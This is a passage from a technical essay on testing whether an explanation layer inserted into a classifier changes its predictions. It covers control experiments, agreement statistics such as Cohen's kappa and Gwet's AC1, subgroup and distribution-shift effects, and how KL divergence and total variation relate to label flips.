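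These three studies are about compression and the software and hardware that run a model, not explanation layers. Their figures come from particular models on particular machines, so a company can't take 0.92% as the noise floor for its own classifier. The true figure could be much higher. When Kasa and colleagues moved their most sensitive classifiers from a graphics processor at 32-bit precision to an ordinary processor at 8-bit precision, 5.6% of labels changed on average and 39% in the worst case.

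The method carries over from compression to an inserted layer because it doesn't depend on why someone modified the model. Like compression, inserting a layer involves a restart and often a different batch size or kernel. The studies also suggest that using 32-bit precision reduces ordinary variation. In both experiments that used it, changing the batch size changed no labels, while with 16-bit numbers it changed 8 to 15 of 2,400 decisions. To isolate the layer's effect, a developer can run both classifiers in 32-bit precision on one machine, then repeat the comparison with the settings the product will use.

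The confidence finding may carry over only in part. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations almost perfectly should mostly change predictions that were nearly tied. A concept layer that discards whatever its concepts don't capture is more like a change to the input, as is adding a request for an explanation to the prompt. Either could reverse confident predictions. The developer can check the top probabilities for the 50 messages whose predictions changed. If many were above 0.9, rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

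The floor also depends on the inputs. In Khan and Tiwari's study, bf16 changed 0.2% of decisions on data like Laya's training data but 2.2% on exam and common-sense questions, where the model's confidence was much lower. The company should run its controls on the same 1,000 messages it used to test the layer.

### Retraining what changed along with the layer

If the developer retrained part of the network or its head along with the layer, the matching control is to retrain the same part without the layer. The Concept Layers experiment did not include this control. It usually matters more than restarting, because retraining can change many labels.

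Several groups have measured how much separately trained copies of a model disagree. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained image classifiers ten times on each dataset. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on each of 13 tasks with five random seeds. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small networks to classify molecules and materials. They trained each copy on a different random resample of the training data, so any two had about 40% of the examples in common.

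| Study | Task | Average disagreement between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 5.7% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 15.2% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 26.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 1.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | QQP, whether two questions mean the same | 4.0% |
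| Zhou and colleagues | BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 5.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | RTE, whether one text implies another | 28.2% |
| Prastalo and Jablonka | Nine chemistry datasets | 8.0% to 21.8% |

Most of this variation barely shows up in accuracy. The image classifiers' accuracy varied by a few tenths of a percentage point from copy to copy. In the chemistry experiments it differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points, on datasets where up to a fifth of the labels changed. On RTE, however, accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 points across the five seeds, so some of the copies probably failed to learn the task at all.

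Watson-Daniels and colleagues link this kind of disagreement to the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. Training produces one of them partly by chance, and the models differ on difficult cases. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that the best-fitting networks of a given size make similar numerical predictions if doubling the size would hardly reduce the error. Their result limits the average squared difference in predictions, but not the number of changed labels.

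Fixing the random seed doesn't necessarily make training runs identical. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained copies of a classifier with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The copies were identical when trained on CPUs. On GPUs, which don't always add numbers in the same order, the weights began to differ within 100 training steps, and the finished classifiers disagreed on 3.7% of images.

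These figures are probably too high for a developer who retrains only a head or a few late layers, since the earlier layers stay the same. They are also the wrong comparison for a developer who used the same training data throughout, because Prastalo and Jablonka's copies differed in their data as well as their seeds. The control has to match the retraining the developer actually did. If the developer retrained the head for five passes over the data, each control head should also get five passes, with its own seed.

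A company can also use the extra copies to find unstable predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test examples by how much their predictions changed in a single additional retraining. The top 30% contained between 58% and 100% of the examples whose labels changed in other retrainings. The company could use such a ranking to check whether its explanation layer changed predictions only for messages whose predictions were already unstable.

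### Inserting a layer that does nothing

The last control is a pass-through layer, which the developer inserts where the explanation layer would go and which passes on the activations unchanged. With a concept layer, the developer skips the conversion to concepts and back, and with a sparse autoencoder, the developer runs the autoencoder but sends the original activations to the next layer. No label can change in exact arithmetic, so any change beyond the restart floor must come from how the developer connected the layer.

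The code might mistakenly convert activations from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers because the explanation layer uses 16-bit weights. In the Laya experiment, 16-bit arithmetic changed almost 1% of decisions. The code might also leave the network in training mode, in which many networks switch off some activations at random.

Even an explanation method that only reads the network can change its arithmetic. PyTorch has a fast implementation of the transformer layer, the building block of most language models, that combines many steps into one. It skips this version when the program is recording gradients for the layer's input or weights. Many explanation methods need gradients to measure how strongly the score responds to each part of the input. When such a method is on, PyTorch computes the same formula step by step, so the last digits can differ, and the predicted class may change if two scores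 are nearly tied. Similarly, a tool that displays attention weights may need the basic implementation of attention, because faster versions don't store the full table of weights.

The pass-through layer detects all of these mistakes at once, but it doesn't show which one is present. If it changes 15 labels but a restart changes only 3, the developer has a mistake to look for before testing the real layer.

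### Comparing the layer with the largest control

Suppose the company runs all four controls on its 1,000 messages, having retrained the classification head along with the layer:

| Comparison with the original classifier | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 0 |
| Restart, largest difference among five runs | 3 |
| Retrained head without the layer, largest of five | 18 |
| Pass-through layer | 2 |
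| Explanation layer with retrained head | 50 |

It should report the 50 changes beside the 18, the highest count among the controls. It shouldn't subtract 18 from 50 and say that the layer changed 32 labels, because effects from different sources don't simply add up.

For example, billing's score for a message might be 0.04 ahead of delivery's. If the layer lowers this lead by 0.06 and a new serving engine raises it by 0.03, the layer alone would change the label, but with both changes billing stays ahead by 0.01. If the layer and the engine each lower the same lead by 0.03 for another message, the label changes only when both are applied.

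Blagojevich and Sunderland found that compressing Clef-flash to 8 bits within vLLM changed 51 decisions, and moving the uncompressed model from transformers to vLLM changed 8. Doing both at once changed 47, fewer than compression alone. For Clef, the corresponding numbers were 39, 13 and 33.

There are limits to how far the total can stray. Call the original classifier A, the control B and the modified classifier C, and let $d$ be the number of inputs on which two of them disagree. Wherever B and C give different labels, A must differ from at least one of them, so $d(B,C)$ can't exceed $d(A,B) + d(A,C)$. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, which gives

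$$|d(A,C) - d(A,B)| \;\le\; d(B,C) \;\le\; d(A,C) + d(A,B)$$

With Clef-flash in transformers as A, the uncompressed model in vLLM as B and the 8-bit version in vLLM as C, the limits are 39 and 55, and the measured value was 51. For the company, the modified classifier and the control that had 18 changes disagree on between 32 and 68 messages. The company has both sets of labels, so it can count the disagreements, and it should do this for all five retrained heads. If the modified classifier disagrees with the retrained heads far more often than they disagree with one another, the layer is having an effect of its own.

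A ratio can help readers judge the size of an effect if they know the denominator. Fifty changes are about 2.8 times the company's largest control and 17 times its restart floor. The denominator matters even more for Clef-flash's 8-bit version for llama.cpp, which had 21 changes. Restarting the uncompressed model in llama.cpp changed nothing, so compression is the likely cause of all 21 within that engine. Comparing them with the 20 changes that came from restarting the 4-bit version in vLLM would make the compression look almost harmless.

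## When a high average misleads

After running its controls, the company knows roughly how many of the 50 changed labels the explanation layer caused, but not whether 95% agreement is good. Two classifiers can agree often just because both are usually right. The agreement rate can also stay high when a classifier stops using a rare label, or when most of the changes fall on one small group of customers.

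### What accuracy alone would produce

In the Concept Layers experiment, the original and modified classifiers were 91.63% and 91.78% accurate on AG News and agreed on 95.57% of the articles. To judge that last figure, imagine two classifiers with the same accuracies whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Both would be right on 0.9163 × 0.9178, or 84.1%, of the articles. Both would be wrong on 0.7%, and if their wrong labels were spread evenly over the other three categories, they would pick the same wrong label a third of the time. For accuracies $a$ and $b$ and $K$ possible labels, the expected agreement is

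$$e = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{K-1}$$

Agreement between unrelated classifiers comes to 84.3% for AG News, which is 15.7 percentage points short of perfect agreement. Bidusa and Markovitch's modified classifier closes 11.2 points of that gap, or about 72%.

Cohen's kappa is the best-known correction of this kind. Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 for comparing people who sort the same cases into categories. It also measures how much of a gap the agreement rate $A$ closes, but it starts from a different expected agreement:

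$$\kappa = \frac{A - e}{1 - e}, \qquad e = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of inputs to which the two models give label $k$. The company's original classifier sends 40% of messages to billing, 34% to delivery and 26% to returns, and the modified classifier sends 39.8%, 33.9% and 26.3%. Randomly shuffling the modified classifier's labels among the messages would still leave 34.3% of them matching the original's. With 95% agreement, kappa is therefore 0.92.

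On AG News, if both classifiers use the four labels about equally often, shuffled labels would match a quarter of the time and kappa is 0.94. The accuracy-based score is 72% for the same 337 changed labels because it uses a different baseline. Kappa's baseline is a classifier that assigns labels without using the text, which would disagree with the original on 75% of the articles. The accuracy baseline is a classifier that uses the text and gets nearly 92% right, which would disagree on only 15.7%. The actual disagreement of 4.43% is about 6% of the first figure and more than a quarter of the second.

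Any competent classifier would do well by kappa's standard. Two classifiers with the AG News accuracies and completely unrelated mistakes would already have a kappa of 0.79. The choice of baseline can also change which result looks best, as the figures for the single general-purpose concept layer with a new head show:

| Dataset | Agreement | Expected from accuracy | Share of gap closed | Kappa, if labels are equally common |
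|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.57% | 84.3% | 72% | 0.94 |
| Yelp | 94.28% | 83.0% | 66% | 0.89 |
| DBpedia | 98.86% | 96.7% | 66% | 0.99 |

DBpedia has the highest agreement and the highest kappa, but its classifiers agree no better than Yelp's after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Klabunde and Lemmerich's normalised scale showed a similar pattern.

### Whether the models make the same mistakes

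A related measure leaves out the labels and asks only whether the two models are right and wrong on the same inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call it error consistency. They count the share of inputs $c_{obs}$ on which both models are right or both are wrong, and compare it with the share that independent mistakes would produce:

$$c_{exp} = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \kappa_{err} = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

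This is Cohen's kappa applied to the labels "right" and "wrong". A value of 0 means the models' mistakes overlap as much as they would by chance, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same inputs. In the company's test, both classifiers were right on 878 messages and both were wrong on 80, so $c_{obs}$ is 95.8%. With accuracies of 90.0% and 89.8%, the agreement expected by chance is 81.8%, which gives an error consistency of 0.77.

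Error consistency ignores changes from one wrong label to another. On Yelp, which has only two labels, it equals the share of the gap closed, 0.66, and it fell to 0.56 when Bidusa and Markovitch kept the original head. On AG News, the published totals are consistent with any value from 0.71, if none of the 337 changes were between wrong labels, to 0.99, if 326 of them were. At the high end, the classifier would err on nearly the same texts as the original but often replace one wrong category with another.

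The classifiers' accuracies also limit their possible error consistency. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate are both right or both wrong on at least 80% of inputs, and chance alone would give 82%, so their error consistency can't fall below −0.11. If one is 90% accurate and the other 80%, they differ in correctness on at least 10% of inputs, and the score can't exceed 0.62. A layer that fixes many mistakes therefore lowers error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the measure where accuracy is neither perfect nor at the level of guessing, since a model that almost never errs leaves few errors to compare.

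Ten people and 16 standard image classification networks trained on ImageNet sorted altered pictures into 16 categories. Some pictures were line drawings, some were black silhouettes, and some combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks' mistakes overlapped with one another's even more than the people's did.

That finding suggests that the accuracy baseline is too low. If networks with different designs tend to fail on the same pictures, any two networks will agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two classifiers each get 99% right on the easy 80% of news articles and 62% right on the hard 20%. Each is still 91.6% accurate overall. Even if their mistakes are unrelated within each group, their expected agreement rises from about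 84% to 87%. If they also choose the same wrong category whenever both misread an article, it rises to 89%, and the concept layer's 95.57% then closes 60% of the gap instead of 72%.

### A student of a different teacher

Nobody knows how hard each article is, so it is better to measure how much unrelated models agree. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses a control that does this in a study of distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Fitting a surrogate works the same way, except that the student is a simpler model.

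Three separately trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate show how a high average can mislead. Because of their accuracy alone, the 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of predictions, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%, even though no model imitates another.

The control needs two teachers trained independently on the same task. One student learns from the first teacher, and a second student learns from the second teacher by the same procedure. The researchers compare both students with the first teacher. If the second student agrees with that teacher about as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from both students being good at the task, and the first student has learned little specific to its teacher.

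In many cases on CIFAR-100, students of an unrelated teacher agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as the student trained to copy it. The teacher was a group of five networks whose probabilities the researchers averaged, and even the best training recipe reached only 86% agreement on test images.

Their ImageNet results suggest something similar. A student with the same architecture as its single-network teacher agreed with it on 85.5% of test images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' separately trained ImageNet classifiers agreed with each other on 84.8%. The comparison is rough because the training details differ, but it would be hard to tell from the agreement rate alone that the student was trained on its teacher's outputs.

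The company could run the same control on a decision tree that explains its message classifier. It would retrain the classifier from a new random seed, fit a second tree to the retrained copy, and compare both trees' predictions with the original classifier's. If the first tree matches the original on 94% of messages and the second on 92%, only two percentage points reflect anything the first tree learned about this particular network. That should worry an auditor who reads the tree as an account of the network's rules, because a tree fitted to another network matches almost as well. An operator who only needs the same labels can rely on the 94% figure. For an inserted layer, the company would fit the layer to the retrained copy's activations, run that copy with the layer in place, and compare its predictions with the original classifier's.

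Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, use a version that takes less compute because it needs no second teacher. They train one student on the teacher's outputs and an identical one on the correct labels, then report how much more often the first agrees with the teacher. They did this with training sets of different sizes, using students with the same architecture as the teacher. The students that gained most in agreement also gained most in accuracy, and no student copied its teacher perfectly. They propose revising Stanton and colleagues' conclusions to say that most of the benefit of distillation goes together with closer agreement, although perfect agreement isn't necessary.

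This version doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, however. With a tenth of CIFAR-100's training images, the student trained on labels was 35.4% accurate and the distilled student 60.8%. If the teacher was about as accurate as a network trained on all the labels (74.4%), and the students' mistakes were unrelated to the teacher's, the first student would agree with the teacher 26% of the time and the second 45%. The distilled student could therefore agree with the teacher 19 points more often without imitating its particular errors. The two students in Stanton and colleagues' control have similar training and probably similar accuracies, so the comparison is cleaner.

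### Rare labels

A bank's fraud detector flags 100 of 10,000 payments. After the bank inserts an explanation layer, the detector flags none. The two versions agree on 9,900 payments, or 99%, even though the new one no longer detects fraud. Kappa is exactly 0, because a classifier that never flags anything would agree with the original on 99% of payments by chance.

Kappa can also make an ordinary agreement rate look alarming. Suppose two versions of a detector agree on 95% of payments. If each flags half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.90. If each flags only 5%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa falls to 0.47, even though the two versions still disagree on the same number of payments. Statisticians call this one of the paradoxes of kappa.

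Whether a kappa of 0.47 is unfair depends on what the bank needs to know. Out of 10,000 payments, each version flags 500, but only 250 are on both lists. An investigator who works through the flagged payments would lose half of the old cases and get 250 new ones, and the low kappa reflects that change well. The 5% disagreement rate is more useful to a manager who wants to know how many customers will be treated differently.

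Kappa also depends on the direction of the changes. Suppose the original classifier marks 200 of 1,000 messages as urgent, and adding the second layer changes 100 labels. If 50 messages lose the mark and 50 gain it, kappa is 0.69. If all 100 gain it, kappa rises to 0.74, because the label frequencies now differ and expected agreement is lower. The modified classifier scores higher in the second case even though it marks 300 messages as urgent, 50% more than the original. Counting how often each model uses each label would reveal the shift.

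### Kappa or AC1

These paradoxes led Gwet to propose a replacement called AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). In one of Gwet's examples, two raters judge whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both answer yes for 118 people and they split on the other 7, so they agree on 94.4%. Yet kappa is −0.02, and Scott's pi, a close relative, is −0.03. Gwet considers such a result counterintuitive.

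Gwet's alternative rests on a different idea of chance. A rater is either certain about a case and correct, or has no idea and flips a coin. Agreement by chance can happen only when at least one rater is guessing, and then it happens half the time. Nobody can see which answers were guesses, so Gwet estimates the share of cases that involve one from the average share $\pi$ of yes answers. The estimate is $4\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 1 when answers are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Halving it gives the chance agreement:

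$$e_{AC1} = 2\pi(1-\pi), \qquad \text{or for } K \text{ labels} \quad \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out the second form, in which $\pi_k$ is the average share of label $k$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa. In the example with 125 people, AC1 is 0.94. When all labels are equally common, both measures have the same chance agreement, so the AG News figure would be 0.94 with either measure.

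Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 uses $2\pi(1-\pi)$ as the rate of chance agreement, when it is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree. As a result, AC1 rises as one label becomes rarer, which is when high agreement is easier to reach. It can be close to 1 even when the two sets of ratings are statistically independent. In their example, two raters each answer yes for 90% of cases and never answer no on the same case. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest rate possible when each answers yes that often, but AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

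Gwet also argued mathematically that AC1 is less biased than kappa as an estimate of the "true" agreement. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet defined the true value using the same framework that produced AC1, so AC1 predictably comes closest to it.

For explanation layers, the fraud example seems to me decisive against using AC1 alone, and the table shows why:

| 10,000 payments | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on flagged | Agreement on unflagged |
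|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each version flags 5,000; 500 labels differ | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95% | 95% |
| Each version flags 500; 500 labels differ | 95% | 0.47 | 0.94 | 50% | 97.4% |
| Original flags 100; modified flags none | 99% | 0 | 0.99 | 0% | 99.5% |

AC1 is 0.99 for a fraud detector that no longer detects fraud. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise found that when all the agreement was on one label, kappa was negative and AC1 stayed close to the plain agreement rate. Gwet's account of guessing also fits trained classifiers poorly. A network that gives two labels similar scores doesn't usually choose between them at random, and it can give a wrong label a high score. Kappa's assumption that labels are assigned to inputs at random is no more realistic, but a kappa near 0 is at least a sign that the agreement may come only from one label being common.

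Verbal grades add to the confusion. Landis and Koch's scale for kappa calls values above 0.8 "almost perfect". Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, also applied it to AC1, and Vach and Gerke note that many others followed. AC1 is usually larger than kappa when one label is rare, so switching from kappa to AC1 can raise the same pair of classifiers by several grades. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1. *Chance-Corrected Interrater Agreement Statistics* (2025), a review with extensive simulations, recommends choosing a statistic based on how common the outcome is and what the raters are like.

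### Agreement for each label

Most of the dispute loses its importance once a developer reports agreement separately for each label. If $n_{kk}$ is the number of inputs to which both models give label $k$, and $n_{k\cdot}$ and $n_{\cdot k}$ are the numbers to which the original and the modified classifier give it, then

$$A_k = \frac{2\,n_{kk}}{n_{k\cdot} + n_{\cdot k}}$$

The last two columns of the table use this formula. In Gwet's example it gives 97.1% for yes and 0% for no, and each side of the argument was focusing on one of these figures. For the company's messages it gives 95.2% for billing, 94.3% for delivery and 95.6% for returns, so no department falls far below the 95% average.

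Even $A_k$ combines two kinds of error, dropped flags and added flags. Suppose a modified fraud detector keeps all 100 of the original's flags and adds 200 more. $A_k$ is 50%, the same as when the two versions flag 500 payments each and share 250. The bank can tell these cases apart by reporting two percentages. The first is how many of the original's flags the modified detector kept, which is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. The other is how many of the modified detector's flags the original also raised, which is 33% in the first case and 50% in the second.

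People on different sides of the kappa debate support measuring agreement by category. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002), a paper in Gwet's series, describes chance-corrected measures as summaries that can't answer every specific question, and suggests restricting the statistic to the category of interest. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which generalises a version of kappa, advises calculating it for each category as well as overall, because the total can obscure a paradox in one category's contribution.

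A separate figure for each label requires enough examples of that label. A random sample of 1,000 payments from the bank would contain about ten that the original detector flags, so one changed label among them would move the retained share by ten percentage points. To get more examples, the bank can run the original detector on a much larger set and keep every payment it flags. It would also need to sample payments that only the modified detector flags, because a test set limited to payments the original flagged would miss any new flags.

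### Groups of people

The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the rates in each group. If $w_g$ is a group's share of the inputs and $d_g$ its disagreement rate, then

$$d = \sum_g w_g d_g$$

Suppose an explanation layer changes 2% of a lender's decisions. The rate could be 1% among the 95% of applicants who apply in English and 21% among the 5% who apply in another language. Among 10,000 applicants, that is 95 changes in the larger group and 105 in the smaller one, so the smaller group has more than half of the changes.

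Overall agreement of 98% can hide much lower agreement within a small group. If the 2% of decisions that changed all fell on a group that makes up 5% of applicants, that group's disagreement rate would be 2% divided by 5%, or 40%. If the group made up 2% of applicants or less, every decision about its members could have changed.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four popular surrogate explanation methods on two kinds of opaque model, using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. They found that fidelity differed significantly between protected groups, such as those defined by sex or race. Training methods designed to protect the worst-off group narrowed the gaps in some settings but not all. The researchers recommend telling users about any remaining gaps.

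A small group has little influence on how a surrogate is fitted, so a simple tree may use its few branches on patterns that matter to the majority. This could cause a gap between groups, but so could the original classifier being less accurate for the small group. Suppose both versions of the lender's classifier are 95% accurate for English-language applicants and 75% accurate for the others. With two possible decisions, unrelated mistakes would make the versions disagree on 9.5% of applicants in the first group and 37.5% in the second. The actual disagreement rate is 1% in the first group, about a tenth of that figure, and 21% in the second, more than half of it, so lower accuracy explains only part of the gap. The lender should also run its restart and retraining controls within each group, since borderline predictions may be more common in one of them.

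People in the small group more often receive explanations that describe a different model from the one that classified them. The lender can look for this by reporting disagreement for each group it can identify, and by checking whether the cases whose predictions changed have something in common. Even if every group average is good, an applicant can still be in a region where a surrogate fits badly.

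### Inputs that differ from the test set

An agreement rate depends on the population of inputs (the evaluation distribution) as well as the two models, so it can change while both models stay the same. If only the mix of groups changes, the lender can calculate the effect. For example, if applicants who use another language grow from 5% to 30% of the total, the overall disagreement rate rises from 2% to 7%. This calculation fails if the new applicants also differ from earlier ones in that group.

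New kinds of input are harder to predict. Khan and Tiwari's results on exam questions were one example. Geirhos and colleagues' comparison is a more dramatic one, although it compares people with networks instead of a classifier with its explanation layer. On ordinary photographs, both were about 96% accurate, so they must have agreed on at least about 92% of them. On the line drawings and the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, people's mistakes overlapped with the networks' about as much as they would by chance. A test on ordinary photographs alone could have made the two seem nearly interchangeable.

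Agreement on one set of images can be a poor guide to agreement on another. Stanton and colleagues trained student networks to match a teacher network. With ordinary crops and mirror images of the training photographs, the students matched the teacher on almost all the training images, and the best of them matched it on 84.5% of the test images. When the researchers combined rotating, flipping and recolouring the training images, a student with the same architecture as its teacher matched it on only 60% of the altered images. Yet this recipe produced better agreement on the test images than some recipes with much higher agreement in training.

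Their experiments also suggest which inputs to use for fitting an imitation. Students that learned from photographs the teacher hadn't trained on matched the teacher more closely on test images, but were less accurate. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers reduced agreement. A company that wants its surrogate to keep matching its classifier on next year's messages will probably gain more from recent, realistic messages than from many artificial ones.

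The company can check for shift before launch by holding back the newest month of messages, or all the messages from one country, and comparing agreement on those messages with agreement on the rest. After launch, it can keep measuring agreement by running both classifiers on a small sample of each day's messages. If disagreement on refund requests rises from 5% to 12% after a change in the returns policy, the company can't tell from the labels alone which classifier is making the new mistakes, but it will know that its original 95% agreement rate no longer holds for the messages it receives.

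## Testing a component inserted inside the network

The company needs only each classifier's labels to measure agreement on new messages. When the explanation layer sits inside the network, the company can also measure how the layer affects the values computed between it and the label. The layer reconstructs the activations imperfectly, which shifts the scores and therefore the probabilities, but the label changes only if the shift is larger than the margin.

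### One error, from activations to label

Suppose the company inserts a sparse autoencoder just before the last layer of its message classifier. To keep the arithmetic short, say there are only four activations. For the complaint about a double charge, they are 3, −1, 2 and 0, and the autoencoder reconstructs them as 2.8, −0.9, 2.1 and 0.2. The squared errors add up to 0.10.

Whether 0.10 is a lot depends on how much the activations vary from message to message. Researchers therefore add up the squared errors over many inputs and divide by the squared distances of the activations from their average. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained:

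$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average. If the average activations are 1, 0, 2 and 0, the squared distance between this message's activations and the average is 5, and the autoencoder leaves 2% of that unexplained.

Without the layer, the message's scores were 2.0 for billing, 1.5 for delivery and 0 for returns. Suppose the error lowers billing to 1.8 and raises delivery to 1.6. This shift depends on which activations the error affects as well as on its size, because some activations matter more than others. If the last layer ignores the fourth activation, an equally large error in that activation alone would leave all three scores unchanged. Conversely, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an imperfect reconstruction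 may miss the features that matter most to the network's behaviour.

The new scores give probabilities of 0.50 for billing, 0.41 for delivery and 0.08 for returns, compared with 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 before. Two measures summarise the change from the original probabilities $p$ to the new ones $q$. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some labels to others, which is 0.07 here:

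$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighting each label by its original probability. It comes to 0.010 here:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The message still goes to billing, because the error cut billing's lead of 0.5 by only 0.3. An error twice as large in the same direction would send it to delivery:

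| Size of the error | Variance unexplained | Billing's lead | Total variation | KL | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | billing |
| Half | 0.5% | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.0025 | billing |
| As above | 2% | 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.010 | billing |
| Double | 8% | −0.10 | 0.141 | 0.041 | delivery |

These measures, averaged over many messages, describe how much the layer disturbs the network at each stage. The last one is the disagreement rate, the share of messages whose label changed.

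### Why KL grows faster than label changes

Each time the error doubles in the table, total variation roughly doubles but KL quadruples. KL can't be negative, and it is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so that point is the bottom of a smooth curve. Curves are flat at the bottom, and a small step away from it raises the height in proportion to the square of the step. For small shifts $\Delta$ in the scores,

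$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2} \operatorname{Var}_p(\Delta)$$

where the variance weights each label by its original probability. The shifts in the example were −0.2, 0.1 and 0. Their variance is 0.020, and half of that is 0.010, as in the table.

The number of changed labels depends on how many messages have small margins. Suppose 10 of the company's 1,000 messages have a margin below 0.1, another 10 have one between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A layer that moves every message's margin by 0.3 can change the label only on the 30 messages with margins below 0.3. It changes about half of these, or 15, because it increases the first choice's lead on the rest. Doubling the shift to 0.6 doubles the number of changed labels to about 30 and quadruples KL.

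Label changes therefore grow roughly with the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter only halves them. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found this pattern in versions of Google's Gemma 3 given extra training to prepare them for compression. Their KL was 29% to 57% of the KL that ordinary compression produced, but they changed 55% to 77% as many decisions, so someone who read only the KL figures would overestimate the benefit.

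### The conversion in 802 altered models

Felicio's main experiment measured how KL and total variation relate to changed decisions. A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary, so each pick is a classification with many possible labels. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 openly available models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared their predictions at every position.

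The share of predictions that changed was usually close to the average total variation. The share divided by the variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so an average total variation of 0.02 usually meant that about 2% of the predicted tokens had changed. KL had no fixed conversion of this kind, because the share divided by the square root of KL ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text.

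Most of this difference arises because researchers average KL over the inputs before taking the square root. For example, suppose there are two sets of 100 messages. The layer causes a KL of 0.01 on every message in the first set, and a KL of 1 on one message and 0 on the rest in the second. The average is 0.01 in both cases, but the layer could change many labels in the first set and at most one in the second. Among Felicio's texts, mathematics problems resembled the second set, because the models were nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence. Wikipedia passages were closer to the first set.

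Within one model and one text, KL is still a good guide to how often predictions change. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL and changed answers on MMLU. Felicio compared pairs of altered copies whose rates of changed predictions differed by at least 10%. Ranking them by KL gave the wrong order in 0.2% of cases when both copies came from the same model and text, but in 10.8% when they came from different models and texts. Ranking by total variation was wrong in 1.3% of those mixed cases. A company comparing two published explanation layers should therefore be wary of comparing KL figures from different datasets.

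A small enough total variation also guarantees that an individual input keeps its label. The label can change only if the total variation on that input is at least half the gap between the original classifier's two highest probabilities, because the old label's loss and the new label's gain must add up to at least the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. In the billing example the gap is 0.226, so a total variation below 0.113 rules out a new label. In the table, 0.070 is below that limit and 0.141 is above it.

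Over many inputs, the same argument limits the disagreement rate $d$. If $F(h)$ is the share of inputs on which the gap is smaller than $h$, then

$$d \;\le\; F(h) + \frac{2\,\text{TV}}{h}$$

If average total variation is 0.01 and 5% of messages have a gap below 0.4, at most 10% of labels can have changed. Felicio's ratio would give about 1%. The altered models typically reached only 16% of their limits, so the ratio near 1 describes how those alterations behaved and isn't mathematically necessary.

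None of the 802 copies contained an explanation layer. Felicio attributes the ratio to most of the alterations disturbing the scores much as random noise would, and recommends checking fine-tuned models and models with added adapters separately. Even in Felicio's later tests of language models, the ratio fell to about 0.91 for one model on computer code. A concept layer that removes the same kind of information from every message is unlikely to act like random noise, so its ratio could be further from 1.

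The company can run both versions of its own classifier and count the changed labels, so it doesn't need a conversion. Total variation is still worth recording because it also measures shifts that don't change a label.

KL divergence and the rate of changed tokens don't show whether the changes do harm. Felicio removed weights from a Gemma model using two methods that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same rate of changed tokens on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 33.3 percentage points with one method and rose by 4.8 points with the other.

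### Running the network on reconstructions

The standard test of a sparse autoencoder is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The researcher runs the network up to that layer, encodes the activations as features, decodes the features, and passes the result to the next layer. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher compares its predictions with those of the unmodified network.

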